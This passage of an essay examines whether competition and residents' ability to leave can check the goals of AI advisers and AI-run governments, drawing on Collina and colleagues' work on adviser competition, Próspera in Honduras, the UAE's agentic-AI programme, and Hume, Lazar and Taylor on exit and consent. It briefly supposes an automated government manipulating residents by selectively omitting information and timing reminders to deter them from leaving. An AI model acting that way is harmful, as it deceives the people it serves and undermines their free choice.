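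Narang and colleagues propose a similar method called probing. A service queries its competitors' models about users it never sees, and trains on the answers. They prove that this limits the service's loss on the whole population if it consults a competitor known to be good, or if most of those it consults are good. In experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews, ordinary training left some models with poor accuracy, and probing closed the gap. Neighbouring governments could exchange information about their rules in the same way. This would help an administrator that neglected villagers out of ignorance, but one that had decided rural health wasn't worth the money would still neglect them after learning how to serve them.

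### Advisers with different biases

Competition may also help people when none of the competitors shares their goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a user, Alice, who has to make a decision and can consult several AI systems, each with its own preferences about what she does. They ask whether she can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, one that wants exactly what she wants.

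The answer depends on the advisers' combined preferences. Suppose a doctor choosing between three drugs consults three AI systems, each owned by the maker of one drug. Each system values good treatment as the doctor does, on a scale from 0 to 1, but adds 0.3 if she prescribes its owner's drug. None of them is a reliable adviser. But if we average their preferences, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

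Collina and colleagues require the user's preferences to be close to some weighted average of the advisers' preferences, with no negative weights and possibly with a constant added. They describe her preferences as lying approximately in the convex hull of theirs, which is the set of all such averages before any constant is added. The largest remaining difference between her preferences and the adjusted average is the alignment error, ε. If the maker of the third drug had no AI system, the average of the other two would give a bonus of 0.15 to their own drugs and nothing to the third. Subtracting a constant of 0.075 would leave an error of 0.075 in either direction.

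Their three main results cover different ways of using the advisers:

- In the first, Alice consults all of them. If a perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to the best decision, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company could gain by changing its own system. She falls short by at most 2ε, which is 0.15 in the example with two drug makers.
- In the second, she reports her beliefs honestly and usually, though not always, picks the option that looks best to her. A perfectly aligned adviser now only has to be able to teach her roughly how good each option is. Her shortfall also includes an allowance for her imprecise estimates and for her occasional wrong choices.
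- In the third, she tries out all the advisers and then uses only the best one. She again falls short of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her by at most 2ε, and this result needs no further assumptions about what she could learn.

The third result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose Alice were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any company could then replace its system with a perfectly aligned one, and Alice would switch to it. If no company wants to do this, each must like the present outcome at least as well as the one Alice would prefer. The weighted average of the companies' preferences must then also rank the present outcome at least as high. Since that average is nearly the same as Alice's own preferences, she can't be doing much worse.

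The second result is weaker in practice than it sounds because its guarantee can require very long conversations between Alice and her advisers. For a choice between two options, guaranteeing estimates accurate to within 0.1 at least 90 percent of the time would take about 60 trillion rounds. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

Collina and colleagues also checked whether the convex-hull condition is plausible. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one set of instructions, representing a person, and under 100 reworded versions, representing imperfect attempts to copy that person. The best weighted average of these versions had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For film ratings, with real viewers' average scores as the target, the improvement was 71 to 75 percent. An unweighted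 average did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single version. In opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

In simulations of small versions of the game in which Alice picks one adviser, with up to six companies, her result was never below the theoretical limit and was usually above it. In most cases, adding the second company improved her result the most, which suggests that even a little competition can help.

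### Why governments are harder to choose between

Collina and colleagues wrote about AI companies, and several of their assumptions fail for governments. Alice makes the decision herself, and the systems can only try to influence her. A doctor can therefore ignore advice she distrusts, but a patient can't ignore an administrator's decision to give her a six-minute appointment. The companies also have a reason to win Alice over because they care what she does even when she uses a competitor's system, whereas an administrator may not care what happens to people in the next region.

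Alice can also change advisers without any burden, whereas a resident has to move. If the burden of moving is 0.2 on the same scale, her government can fall short of a perfectly aligned rival by almost that much without losing her to that rival. For most people, this burden is probably large compared with the 2ε in the theorem, so it, rather than the mixture of goals on offer, would limit how badly a government could treat them.

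Another difficulty is that residents want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. If each company can offer every user a separate policy, and a version of the convex-hull condition holds for each user, everyone does nearly as well as she would with her own perfectly aligned adviser. If each company must use one policy for everybody, the same condition isn't enough, and the companies may settle on systems that tell users essentially nothing. A company may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. The guarantee returns under some further assumptions and a stronger condition, roughly that there are companies whose own preferences are weighted combinations of their users' preferences. In the survey data, this stronger condition fitted about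 40 percent less well.

Governments are mostly like companies with one policy, since a law on waiting lists applies to everybody on the list. An AI administrator could in principle treat each resident differently, which would bring it closer to the favourable case. But it could also use that power to make special offers only to people who were likely to leave, like the surgeon in the previous section. In the model, advising one user takes nothing away from another, but hospital appointments are scarce, so an administrator that gave one patient more time would have to take it from someone else.

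The convex-hull condition requires governments whose goals differ in the right directions. If one government undervalues long appointments and another overvalues them, some weighting of their goals may come close to what a patient wants. But no weighting will if every government undervalues long appointments, however many governments there are.

The model also assumes that each company commits to its system before Alice chooses. Collina and colleagues consider this realistic for current AI, because training a new system is slow and expensive, but they expect it to become less realistic as systems change more between conversations. An administrator that retrains on its residents can change its policy after they have sold their houses and moved in. A patient who chose a region for its long appointments might find them shorter two years later because newer residents cared more about waiting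 times. Founders who wrote the region's goals into a contract with each new resident would come closer to the commitment that the theorems assume.

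## What have charter cities and states without a vote for most residents shown?

The founders of a charter city commit to written rules before anyone moves in, so that people know what they are joining. The economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in 2009 as a way for poor countries to escape bad rules, such as courts that don't enforce contracts. Reforming an existing city is slow because people who benefit from the old rules fight to keep them. Romer thought a new city on empty land could avoid this fight, since only people who wanted the new rules would come.

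### Romer's guarantor and Yarvin's owners

In Romer's scheme, a poor country supplies the land, but its next government might dislike the city and cancel the charter. He therefore wanted a second country with a good record of government to guarantee and enforce the charter. He often cited Hong Kong, where Britain supplied the rules and huge numbers of people left mainland China to live under them. Hong Kong's residents had little or no vote for most of that time, and in Romer's scheme, too, people consent mainly by moving to the city.

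If an AI ran such a city and the charter promised long medical appointments, a patient whose appointments got shorter could complain to the foreign government that guarantees the charter. But she would be relying on that government to make an effort to help a distant city where none of its voters live.

In 2008, Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed a scheme called Patchwork, in which thousands of small sovereign territories, each owned by a company, replace today's states. Shareholders choose the manager. Residents have no vote, and their only remedy for bad government is to leave. Yarvin expected owners to treat residents well, as a hotel treats its guests, because a badly run territory would lose people and its shares would fall.

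Romer's charter binds the ruler, and an outsider is responsible for enforcing it. Yarvin wanted no authority above the owner, so only the fear of losing residents would restrain the owner. Critics doubt that people can move as easily as this assumes. In *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, the blogger wyclif discusses Dubai and Singapore, but his objection also applies to Yarvin's Patchwork. He complains that people who argue from choice pretend "countries are like brands in a supermarket", when moving brings huge practical and cultural difficulties even for the rich.

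Another objection is that an owner with its own police and no higher authority over it could close the border, as East Germany did. Defenders can reply that this would frighten off future residents, but that would deter only an owner who wants more residents. Yarvin saw part of this problem. He asked what a profit-seeking owner should do with people who can't support themselves, and suggested sealing them in cells with virtual reality to keep them occupied. If machines did most of the work, an owner might put most of the population in that category.

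### How Honduras got its zones

Honduras came closest to trying Romer's idea. A coup in 2009 had isolated the country, and Porfirio Lobo's government, which took office in 2010, sought foreign capital. Fernando García Rodríguez, a former economy minister who later led the state's campaign against the zones, told the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria that Romer's conditions for helping were a code of ethics, a board of eminent people to supervise it, sites in thinly populated countryside and a well-governed country as guarantor. The government didn't meet them, and Romer left.

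Honduras's Supreme Court struck down this first version. By García Rodríguez's account, Congress then dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it and passed a new law in June 2013. The law allowed zones known as ZEDEs, from the Spanish for "zones for employment and economic development", to have their own regulations, taxes and courts. It resembled Romer's charter but did not include the guarantor he had proposed.

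Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, is the best known of these zones. According to Marco Cremaschi, also writing in la diaria, a Delaware company created the project in 2017 with about $120 million, some of it from the Silicon Valley investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. The zone formally began in 2020. It can borrow regulations from 36 legal systems or write its own, and private arbitrators settle disputes. Companies can pay as little as 1 percent of gross income in tax, while the national rate is about 25 percent of profits, so a firm whose profit is 4 percent of its sales would pay about the same under either.

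Próspera's residents have some say in the zone's rules, but less than the company does. According to accounts from its early years, residents and landowners would elect five of the nine council members, and the company would appoint the other four. A new rule needed six votes, so the company could block any rule. A national committee appointed the zone's senior officials. García Rodríguez claims that 17 of the 21 people on Próspera's board were libertarians, and he describes the project as an experiment in doing without the state.

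It is hard to say how many people live in Próspera. Próspera claims on its website to have more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries and more than 500 active companies, but no independent body seems to have published a count. Permanent residency costs about $1,000, so the 1,700 may well include people who bought the status and live elsewhere. Cremaschi reports that builders have finished only one residential block, although the original plan was for 38,000 inhabitants by 2030, and that most of the 200 or so companies he mentions operate virtually.

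Próspera has widened the range of goals people can choose between, at least in medicine. It advertises itself as the most flexible jurisdiction in the world for health and biotechnology, and relies on insurance to make firms follow the rules. The American businessman Bryan Johnson, who is trying to slow his own ageing, had a gene therapy there in 2024, according to Próspera. García Rodríguez says that researchers in the zone work without the certification that medical research normally requires. People who think drug regulators are too cautious can go there because investors saw a market for such a place. Investors would find chronically ill patients who want longer appointments less attractive as customers.

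### Repeal, and a claim for $10.7 billion

Voters outside the zones ended them by electing Xiomara Castro, who had made abolishing them a central promise of her presidential campaign. After she took office in January 2022, Congress repealed the law that authorized them.

The investors responded in December 2022 by claiming up to $10.775 billion under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, as El Periódico Honduras reported in *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022). They argued that Honduras had guaranteed them 50 years of legal stability. The case went to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Cremaschi puts $10 billion at about 40 percent of the country's annual output. The claim is roughly ninety times the project's initial capital, so most of it is presumably for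 profits the investors expected to make.

Castro's government then withdrew Honduras from ICSID, giving notice in February 2024 and leaving that August. This didn't stop the cases already under way, and investors brought new ones, as La Prensa noted in *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*. The country faced 14 pending claims by the summer of 2026.

On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled against the zones. According to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, the judges agreed unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional, and ruled eight to seven that they had been void from the beginning. The second ruling matters to anyone who had bought property or signed a contract there, because it casts doubt on everything the zones' officials had done.

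Weeks later the municipality of Roatán shut down a Texan outsourcing firm with at least 37 Honduran employees. La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede* reports the mayor's explanation that the firm had no municipal permit and paid no municipal taxes. Próspera replied that the firm operated under the zone's permits and taxes, which Congress had authorised. Choosing a jurisdiction is of limited use if the surrounding state doesn't recognise it.

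The investors did better in international arbitration. In early 2025, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*, the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to the local courts first. They reasoned that this would have been futile because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal.

### A friendlier president and a treason complaint

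In November 2025 Hondurans elected Nasry Asfura president. His National Party had created the zones, and Donald Trump had endorsed him. Asfura signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and Honduras was due to rejoin that August. Próspera's supporters expected a settlement.

The state's lawyers seem to have become tougher instead. *Próspera Under Attack*, published in Stone Cold Truth, the newsletter of Trump's ally Roger Stone, claims that they threatened the zone's companies with tax audits in their latest arbitration brief, and that Roatán's local government had declared 267 businesses there illegal. Stone is campaigning for Próspera, so this is one side's account.

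On 15 September 2026 Próspera swore in a lawyer, Alberto Hernández Franks, as its "civil prosecutor". Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) lists duties including enforcing the zone's rules and collecting unpaid taxes. Within a week the office that represents the Honduran state in court had filed a criminal complaint against him and Jorge Colindres, the zone's chief official. El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición* lists the alleged offences as treason and usurping public functions. The company responded by proposing talks to settle which rules now apply to its investment and then look for a way to preserve it. In October the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling. The arbitration claim was still open.

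Residents' departures played almost no part in any of this. According to Cremaschi, Próspera spends the taxes it raises only inside the zone, so the national treasury would lose almost no revenue if all its residents left. By contrast, even a one in ten chance of losing the investors' claim in full would give Honduras an expected loss of more than $1 billion. In effect, the treaty gave investors the kind of guarantor Romer had wanted for everyone. The arbitrators can award money but can't reopen the zone, and someone who only rented a flat there has no claim.

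Hondurans who never joined Próspera would have to pay any award. They include people in Crawfish Rock, an Afro-Caribbean village next to the site, where some residents have feared losing their land since the project began. The promoters' insistence that joining is voluntary doesn't answer the villagers' complaint, because people already lived around the site.

Próspera's arbitration claim against Honduras hasn't saved the zone so far, though it has probably kept the Honduran government willing to talk. Próspera's own government had little reason to fear departures, since it had few residents and served mainly investors and companies. It was also run by human managers. It therefore can't show whether an AI administrator would change its goals to keep people.

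### A country of residents without votes

The United Arab Emirates has more than ten million residents, and nearly nine in ten are foreigners, who can't vote. Only citizens whom the country's rulers have put on a list of electors can vote, and they elect just half of a forty-member advisory council. Wyclif argues that rulers in places like Dubai base their legitimacy on people having chosen to come, whether as accountants from London or building workers from Pakistan. He thinks exit can complement democracy by letting minorities escape a hostile majority, but he suspects that people who see moving as a way of voting will feel less need for a ballot.

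The government does compete for some of these people. A foreigner's right to live in the country has traditionally depended on an employer, and many workers who lose their job must soon find another or leave. In 2019 the government introduced "golden" visas, which now last ten years, for investors and people with scarce skills. In late 2020, after many foreigners had left during the pandemic, it relaxed laws on alcohol and on unmarried couples living together. In 2022 it added a five-year visa for skilled workers and freelancers that doesn't require an employer's sponsorship, and let some people stay longer after losing a job.

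Those changes are decent evidence that a government can alter rules people care about to attract residents who have no vote. They don't prove that the departures caused them, since the state had begun courting investors before the pandemic. It has also courted people selectively, and construction labourers gained much less than investors. A foreigner thinking of protesting has to consider that the government controls her residence permit.

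### Half the government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the UAE announced that within two years it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the government would assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopted the technology. This gives ministers a reason to automate a service before working out how people can object to it.

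In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, including those for foreign residents, as WAM reported in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). It also made each minister responsible for a team to carry out the change, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees. Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026) reports that the first four agents started work that month, in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Of these, tax auditing looks the most likely to produce decisions that people want to challenge.

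The Cabinet approved the full strategy on 25 November. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the government wants to at least halve the time its operations take and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 percent, though it isn't obvious how anyone would measure the second target. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. Faisal adds that 17 partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, have joined, and some of them presumably supply other governments too. AI systems and human reviewers are to audit the agents continuously.

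The target may have softened. In April the government aimed for autonomous decision-making, but its November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. The difference may be only in wording, but if it is real, it changes what the 50 percent means. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company in the UAE, told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that the target was achievable if it counted services in which AI merely assists. He thought problems of trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. By late November the government had a strategy, a platform and a handful of agents, which is far short of covering half of its operations.

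### What residents can refuse or contest

People will use the new system mainly through Mira, an AI assistant that takes requests in ordinary language and is due to start in March 2027. Sky News Arabia (2026) describes it as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If "exclusive" is meant literally, residents who would rather deal with a clerk may not be able to.

The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government and is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on a similar programme, gives people more choice in some matters. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes AutoGov, an optional service that has been renewing licences, paying bills and booking routine health appointments since October 2025. Residents have less choice over their health records. Clinics must share these through a central exchange,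 and the rules don't require the patient's written consent. A patient can ask the clinic that collected her records to limit the sharing, but Rashid couldn't establish whether she can refuse AI analysis of them while still letting her doctors use them.

UAE officials have said much more in public about the speed of federal services than about appeals. The targets in the November strategy cover time, accuracy, training and secure infrastructure. Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) quotes a software executive who says that residents will expect to know how the system makes decisions and to be able to reach a human, but a vendor's forecast doesn't give them a legal right to either. Another executive in the article looks forward to agents that renew a residence permit before its holder remembers it is due. This would save people a lot of trouble, but it would also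 let an automated system decide whether someone without a vote may stay in the country. A foreigner contesting a refusal might have to do so while her right to remain was running out.

### Who sets the goals

Under the UAE's plans, its rulers keep control of the goals. In September the prime minister unveiled a system of 32 AI assistants that will analyse draft laws and policies and advise ministers on them. It will evaluate proposals against national priorities, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). By the test used for hospital waits and clinics, these priorities are the system's goals, and ministers choose them. A system that reads every proposal could still shift them a little over the years through how it interprets a vague priority such as prosperity.

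Officials may also have fewer chances to object. Ruba Al Hassan, who directs strategy at the Abu Dhabi department responsible for the programme, told Rashid that when government bodies meet, they agree on a shared goal before discussing anything else. "There is no more fighting," she said. Quarrels between ministries are unpleasant, but governments sometimes learn from them that a goal is bad.

Surveys suggest that UAE residents are content. Rashid cites a 2026 poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 86 percent of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53 percent across 28 other countries. The National reports 92 percent satisfaction with priority digital services. The government has surely earned some of this approval, since the services are fast and the country is rich. But people who came to dislike the UAE may have left before the survey,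 and foreigners whose permits depend on the government may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

Nobody yet knows whether people would leave the UAE because they objected to an AI system's goals, or whether the government would change those goals if they did. The project is too new, and foreigners already leave for many other reasons, such as rent or the end of a contract. The visa reforms suggest that the government will make some effort to keep people it needs. But it needs them largely for their work, and if machines took that over, it could stop renewing their permits.

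## Who is able to leave, and does staying count as consent?

Rulers who give residents no vote can still claim to govern by consent, on the grounds that anyone who objected could have left. An automated government could defend its goals the same way, by arguing that residents can see roughly what the AI administrator is trying to do and have stayed although nobody is making them.

John Locke wrote in the 1680s that people tacitly agree to obey a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man on a ship "freely consents to the dominion of the master" when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Hume was comparing the man to a poor peasant or craftsman who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

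### Does staying show agreement?

The argument from exit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. You may leave.
2. You stay.
3. Anyone who may leave and stays accepts the government's goals.
4. So you accept the government's goals.

"You may leave" can mean that nobody will stop you, or that you could actually go. Hume's peasant is free to leave only in the first sense. His staying can count as consent only if he is also free in the second, because if he couldn't have left, his staying isn't evidence that he wanted to stay.

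Staying counts as consent only if it is a choice. Hume thought people could consent by staying only if they believed the matter was up to them, and that most people born under a government believed they owed it obedience from birth. Fewer people think that way now. But someone who has always lived in Leeds because her family does has probably never considered the council's goals and decided to accept them. Even if she had, retraining could have changed an automated administrator's goals since then.

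The third premise is the weakest, since people choose a whole place at once. Suppose a woman values her family, work and friends where she lives at 10, but subtracts 3 because she detests the health service's goal. A neighbouring region has a health service she likes, but life there would be worth only 5 to her. She stays, because 7 is more than 5, but she still rejects the goal. She would stay even if the government pursued it so much more harshly that she subtracted nearly 5 instead of 3. The more she loves the place for other reasons, the less we can infer about its government from her staying.

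Hume did accept that staying sometimes means consent. The truest case, he thought, was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. An accountant who moves from London to Dubai fits this case, and so would a settler who had read a charter city's rules. Hume also noticed that rulers expect less allegiance from such people than from natives, who never chose their country.

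Hume thought consent was the best foundation for a government's authority, but so rare that there must be others. An automated government could likewise appeal to its results, but it would then have to show that its goals were good, not just that residents had accepted them.

### Lazar on systems that are easy to leave

The argument that staying counts as consent should be stronger where leaving takes little effort. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) considers search engines, social networks and other systems through which people now deal with one another. The companies that run them govern their users by setting and enforcing rules. Most have competitors, and a user who switches keeps her house and her job. Lazar gives three reasons why the option to leave still doesn't justify the companies' power.

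Individual consent has limits, because if enough other people accept a system, a person has to live with its effects whether she accepts it or not. Suppose nearly everyone in a region lets the health service's AI learn from their records, and it can then predict the illnesses of the few who refused. A patient who signs up after that shows only that she would rather be predicted with the benefits than without them. Some goods, such as healthy public debate, also belong to a group, and Lazar thinks the right to manage them has to come from the group.

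Consent also needs a reasonable alternative, since a choice between two awful systems gives authority to neither. A reasonable alternative would have to be a system that someone already governs fairly and has a right to govern, so we still have to decide what good government requires. It would also be odd if the administrator of a badly run northern region gained a right to go on governing badly because patients could move to a well-run southern one, which would then bear the burden of treating them.

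His remaining objection is that the argument treats power as a threat only to people's liberty. People also have a claim to be the equals of those who govern them, and to decide together on the rules they share. A ruler who says "take it or leave it" denies both claims, even if leaving is easy.

Defenders of Yarvin's Patchwork would reject this last point, because hotel guests don't expect to help run the hotel. But unlike a resident, a hotel guest who is unhappy can go home. The point about alternatives seems hardest to answer for governments, since most people can choose among far fewer countries than search engines.

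Lazar asks instead whether people can resist. If they can protest or refuse without much personal sacrifice and choose not to, that suggests some acceptance. This is better evidence than staying, because people can protest a single goal. But people may also keep quiet because they expect protest to fail. In Clark and colleagues' game, the nurse who couldn't leave kept quiet because a complaint would have achieved nothing, and she would have done so even if complaining had taken almost no effort.

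### Taylor's case for paying people to leave

In *Exit Left*, Taylor (2017) defends exit mainly because being able to leave protects people from arbitrary power, whether or not those who stay have consented. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her at will and with impunity. Republicans usually rely on votes, courts and constitutions to prevent this. Taylor thinks they have neglected a simpler protection, the ability to go elsewhere, which makes it harder for husbands, employers and city officials to mistreat people.

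Taylor accepts that a right to leave does little for someone who can't afford to use it. He cites U.S. figures showing that about half of college graduates leave their birth state by age 30, compared with 27 percent of people who finished only high school and 17 percent of those who dropped out. Poorer people rely more on nearby relatives in hard times, know less about jobs and schools in distant cities, and may lose welfare payments if they move to another state. Taylor therefore wants the government to pay for exit through better information, benefits that move with the person, and vouchers for moving to another city.

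Taylor's evidence for vouchers is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment from the 1990s. Its organisers picked public housing residents in five cities at random and offered them counselling and a voucher to move to a less poor district. Five years later, these residents had less obesity and better mental health than a comparison group, but they earned no more. Taylor suggests their earnings didn't rise because they moved within a city rather than to one with more jobs. The experiment shows that paying for moves can help movers, but it didn't test whether officials in the districts they left behaved any better, and his argument about power depends on that.

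Taylor acknowledges that exit works best between neighbourhoods and cities. He writes that emigration is too difficult and expensive to be an effective check at the national level, except for wealthy individuals and multinational companies. The national government also has to fund the vouchers, so voters must keep it willing to do so. On this account, exit could be a substantial check in a federation with many regional AI administrators, but hardly any check in a country with a single national one.

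### A right to leave without a right to enter

International law protects the right to leave a country but gives no general right to enter another. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty most states have joined, both say that everyone may leave any country, including their own. Under the Covenant, a government may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary for reasons such as national security or public health.

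Neither the 1951 Refugee Convention nor the Global Compact for Migration gives anyone a right to enter a country that isn't their own. The Convention comes closest, by forbidding states to send refugees back to places where they would be in danger because of, for example, their religion or political opinions. It doesn't cover a patient who objects to six-minute appointments. The Compact, which members of the United Nations adopted in 2018, isn't binding, and it respects each state's right to decide who enters and stays.

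Within a country, the right to leave one place and the right to enter another usually go together. The United States Supreme Court confirmed in 1999 that Americans may settle in any state, and European Union citizens have a similar but more conditional right across its member countries. China is an exception because its household registration system makes it harder for rural people to move to the big coastal cities. According to Taylor, this disperses dissent and makes Communist rule more stable.

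The United Nations estimates that 304 million people were international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, up from 2.9 percent in 1990. The count covers people living outside their country of birth or, where birthplace isn't known, outside their country of citizenship (Destatis, *304 million migrants worldwide*).

Staying in a country doesn't show consent to its government, because far more people want to leave than prepare to. In Gallup's worldwide polling for 2023, about 16 percent of adults, or more than 900 million people, said they would like to move permanently to another country if they could. In its polls from 2010 to 2015, about 66 million adults were planning to move within a year, and about 23 million of those had begun to prepare. Many of the others who wanted to move were probably daydreaming, and wanting to leave a country isn't the same as objecting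 to its government, but the gap between wishing and preparing is far too wide for staying to count as approval.

Some people migrate without permission. The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* finds that restricting legal routes shifts migration to more dangerous routes rather than stopping it. Hume's comparison of leaving one's country to leaping from a ship into the ocean is close to literal for some of these migrants. Since 2014 the organisation has recorded 81,912 migrant deaths worldwide, more than half by drowning.

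### Who is least able to go

Children can't leave on their own. Their parents decide where they live, so a fifteen-year-old who hates what an AI administrator has done to her school can neither vote nor move away. Having children can also keep a parent from leaving. Under the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, which about a hundred countries have joined, a parent who shares custody generally can't take a child to live abroad without the other parent's agreement or a court's permission.

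Carers are in a similar position. Many countries let a foreign worker bring her spouse and young children but make it very hard to bring an elderly father who needs help getting dressed. If she leaves, someone else has to look after him, so an automated government that cuts his home care makes it even harder for her to go.

The obstacles Taylor describes inside one rich country are much larger for poor people trying to move across borders, where a visa may also depend on savings, a degree or a job offer. Sick people face an additional barrier. Australia and Canada, for example, can refuse a visa to someone whose expected medical care would be too expensive. Patients who want longer appointments because of a chronic illness are therefore among the people other countries least want to admit.

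A serious weakness of exit as a check on a government's goals is that the people a bad goal hurts most are often the ones who can't leave, and the injury itself may be what keeps them there. A healthy software engineer could leave over the health service's goals but has little reason to care about them.

### Closing the door

Governments have long known that people who can leave are harder to control. Hume mentions a Roman knight whom the emperor Tiberius's regime treated as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians, and a Russian ban on travel under pain of death. He even thought that a ruler whose subjects were leaving in large numbers would be right to stop them. He argued that subjects kept from leaving could not be said to have stayed by choice.

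East Germany sold permission to leave. According to Taylor, between 1963 and 1989 it let West Germany buy the freedom of about 33,000 people at set prices, such as 4,500 Deutschmarks for a separated family member and 96,000 for a political prisoner.

Eritrea still bans its citizens from leaving without an exit visa, as Cuba did until 2013. Democracies impose narrower restrictions. The United States, for example, refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. Some governments also pursue people who have already left. In 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in their country's Istanbul consulate, and in 2021 Belarus diverted a passenger plane to arrest a critic on board. Belarus later stopped renewing passports at its embassies, so an exile whose passport expires has to go home or live without one. Freedom House, an American research group, counted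 about 1,200 physical attacks, abductions and similar acts by 48 governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024.

Software already enforces some travel restrictions. Until a reform in 2019, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. He could give or cancel it through a government app, which could also text him when she used her passport. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who haven't paid court-ordered debts, and booking systems refuse to sell them plane tickets. By the end of 2018, these systems had blocked 17.5 million attempted purchases, according to official figures.

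An AI administrator could make restrictions on leaving much harder to evade. Lazar points out that laws have to leave people able to disobey, whereas a designer can remove the option. He calls this pre-emptive governance. Automated gates would also replace guards, who can disobey. On the night the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, raised the barrier for the crowd without orders.

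But the administrator wouldn't need to ban anything. Lazar notes that in digital systems, people can do only what somebody has made possible. If nobody builds a way to transfer medical records, school results or pension rights to another country, leaving means giving them up. The nurse's job offer was worth 0.4 to her, so if she had to give up pension rights worth 0.5 to take it, her exit would no longer be credible.

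An automated government could also influence a resident's wish to leave. Lazar uses the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term "hypernudging" for systems that make preferred choices easy and others awkward, and keep adjusting to each person's behaviour. If she asked the government's assistant about hospitals abroad, it might accurately report their waiting times but leave out how long their appointments last. If the government knew she had just requested a birth certificate or closed a bank account, it could choose that moment to remind her of everything she would lose by leaving. This is speculative, and no government is known to do it. It would also be hard to prove, since a government that gives good reasons to stay may simply be governing well.

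### Refusing the machine without moving

Most people who object to an automated decision don't want to emigrate, and would be content for a person to look at their case. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives them some protection when a fully automated decision about them has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a benefit.

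The rule doesn't apply if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision is necessary for a contract with her. In those cases she can still give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The third exception matters more for government. It lets national or EU law authorise automated decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards, so a state can largely exempt itself by legislation. Germany has done so cautiously. Since 2017 its general law on administration has allowed fully automated official decisions only where a specific rule permits them and officials would have had no discretion.

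The word "entirely" leaves another way around the rule, since a clerk could approve every recommendation without reading it. European regulators say that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

California's rules, which its privacy agency completed in 2025, come closer to a true opt-out. From January 2027, businesses that use automated systems to replace human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care must tell people beforehand and generally let them refuse. A business can often avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. But the rules cover businesses, not the state's own agencies, so they won't help a Californian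 refuse an algorithm at the benefits office.

Both laws are about who decides a case. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) observe that rights to an explanation or to contest a decision mostly let individuals correct or clarify what a system produces. They propose a broader right for communities to help set a system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, for example through local AI councils and public audits. They also warn that participation, which is a form of voice, can become merely symbolic if nobody has to act on it.

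Refusing an automated decision can still affect the goals. A human official may quietly apply a different goal. A doctor with some discretion might give a frightened patient twenty minutes regardless of the target, though this helps only that patient. Human decisions can also be compared with the system's. If doctors grant long appointments to 40 percent of the patients who opt out and the system grants them to 5 percent of similar patients, the gap shows how strongly the system favours short ones. For this to change the goal, somebody with authority over it would have to look at the figures and care about the gap.

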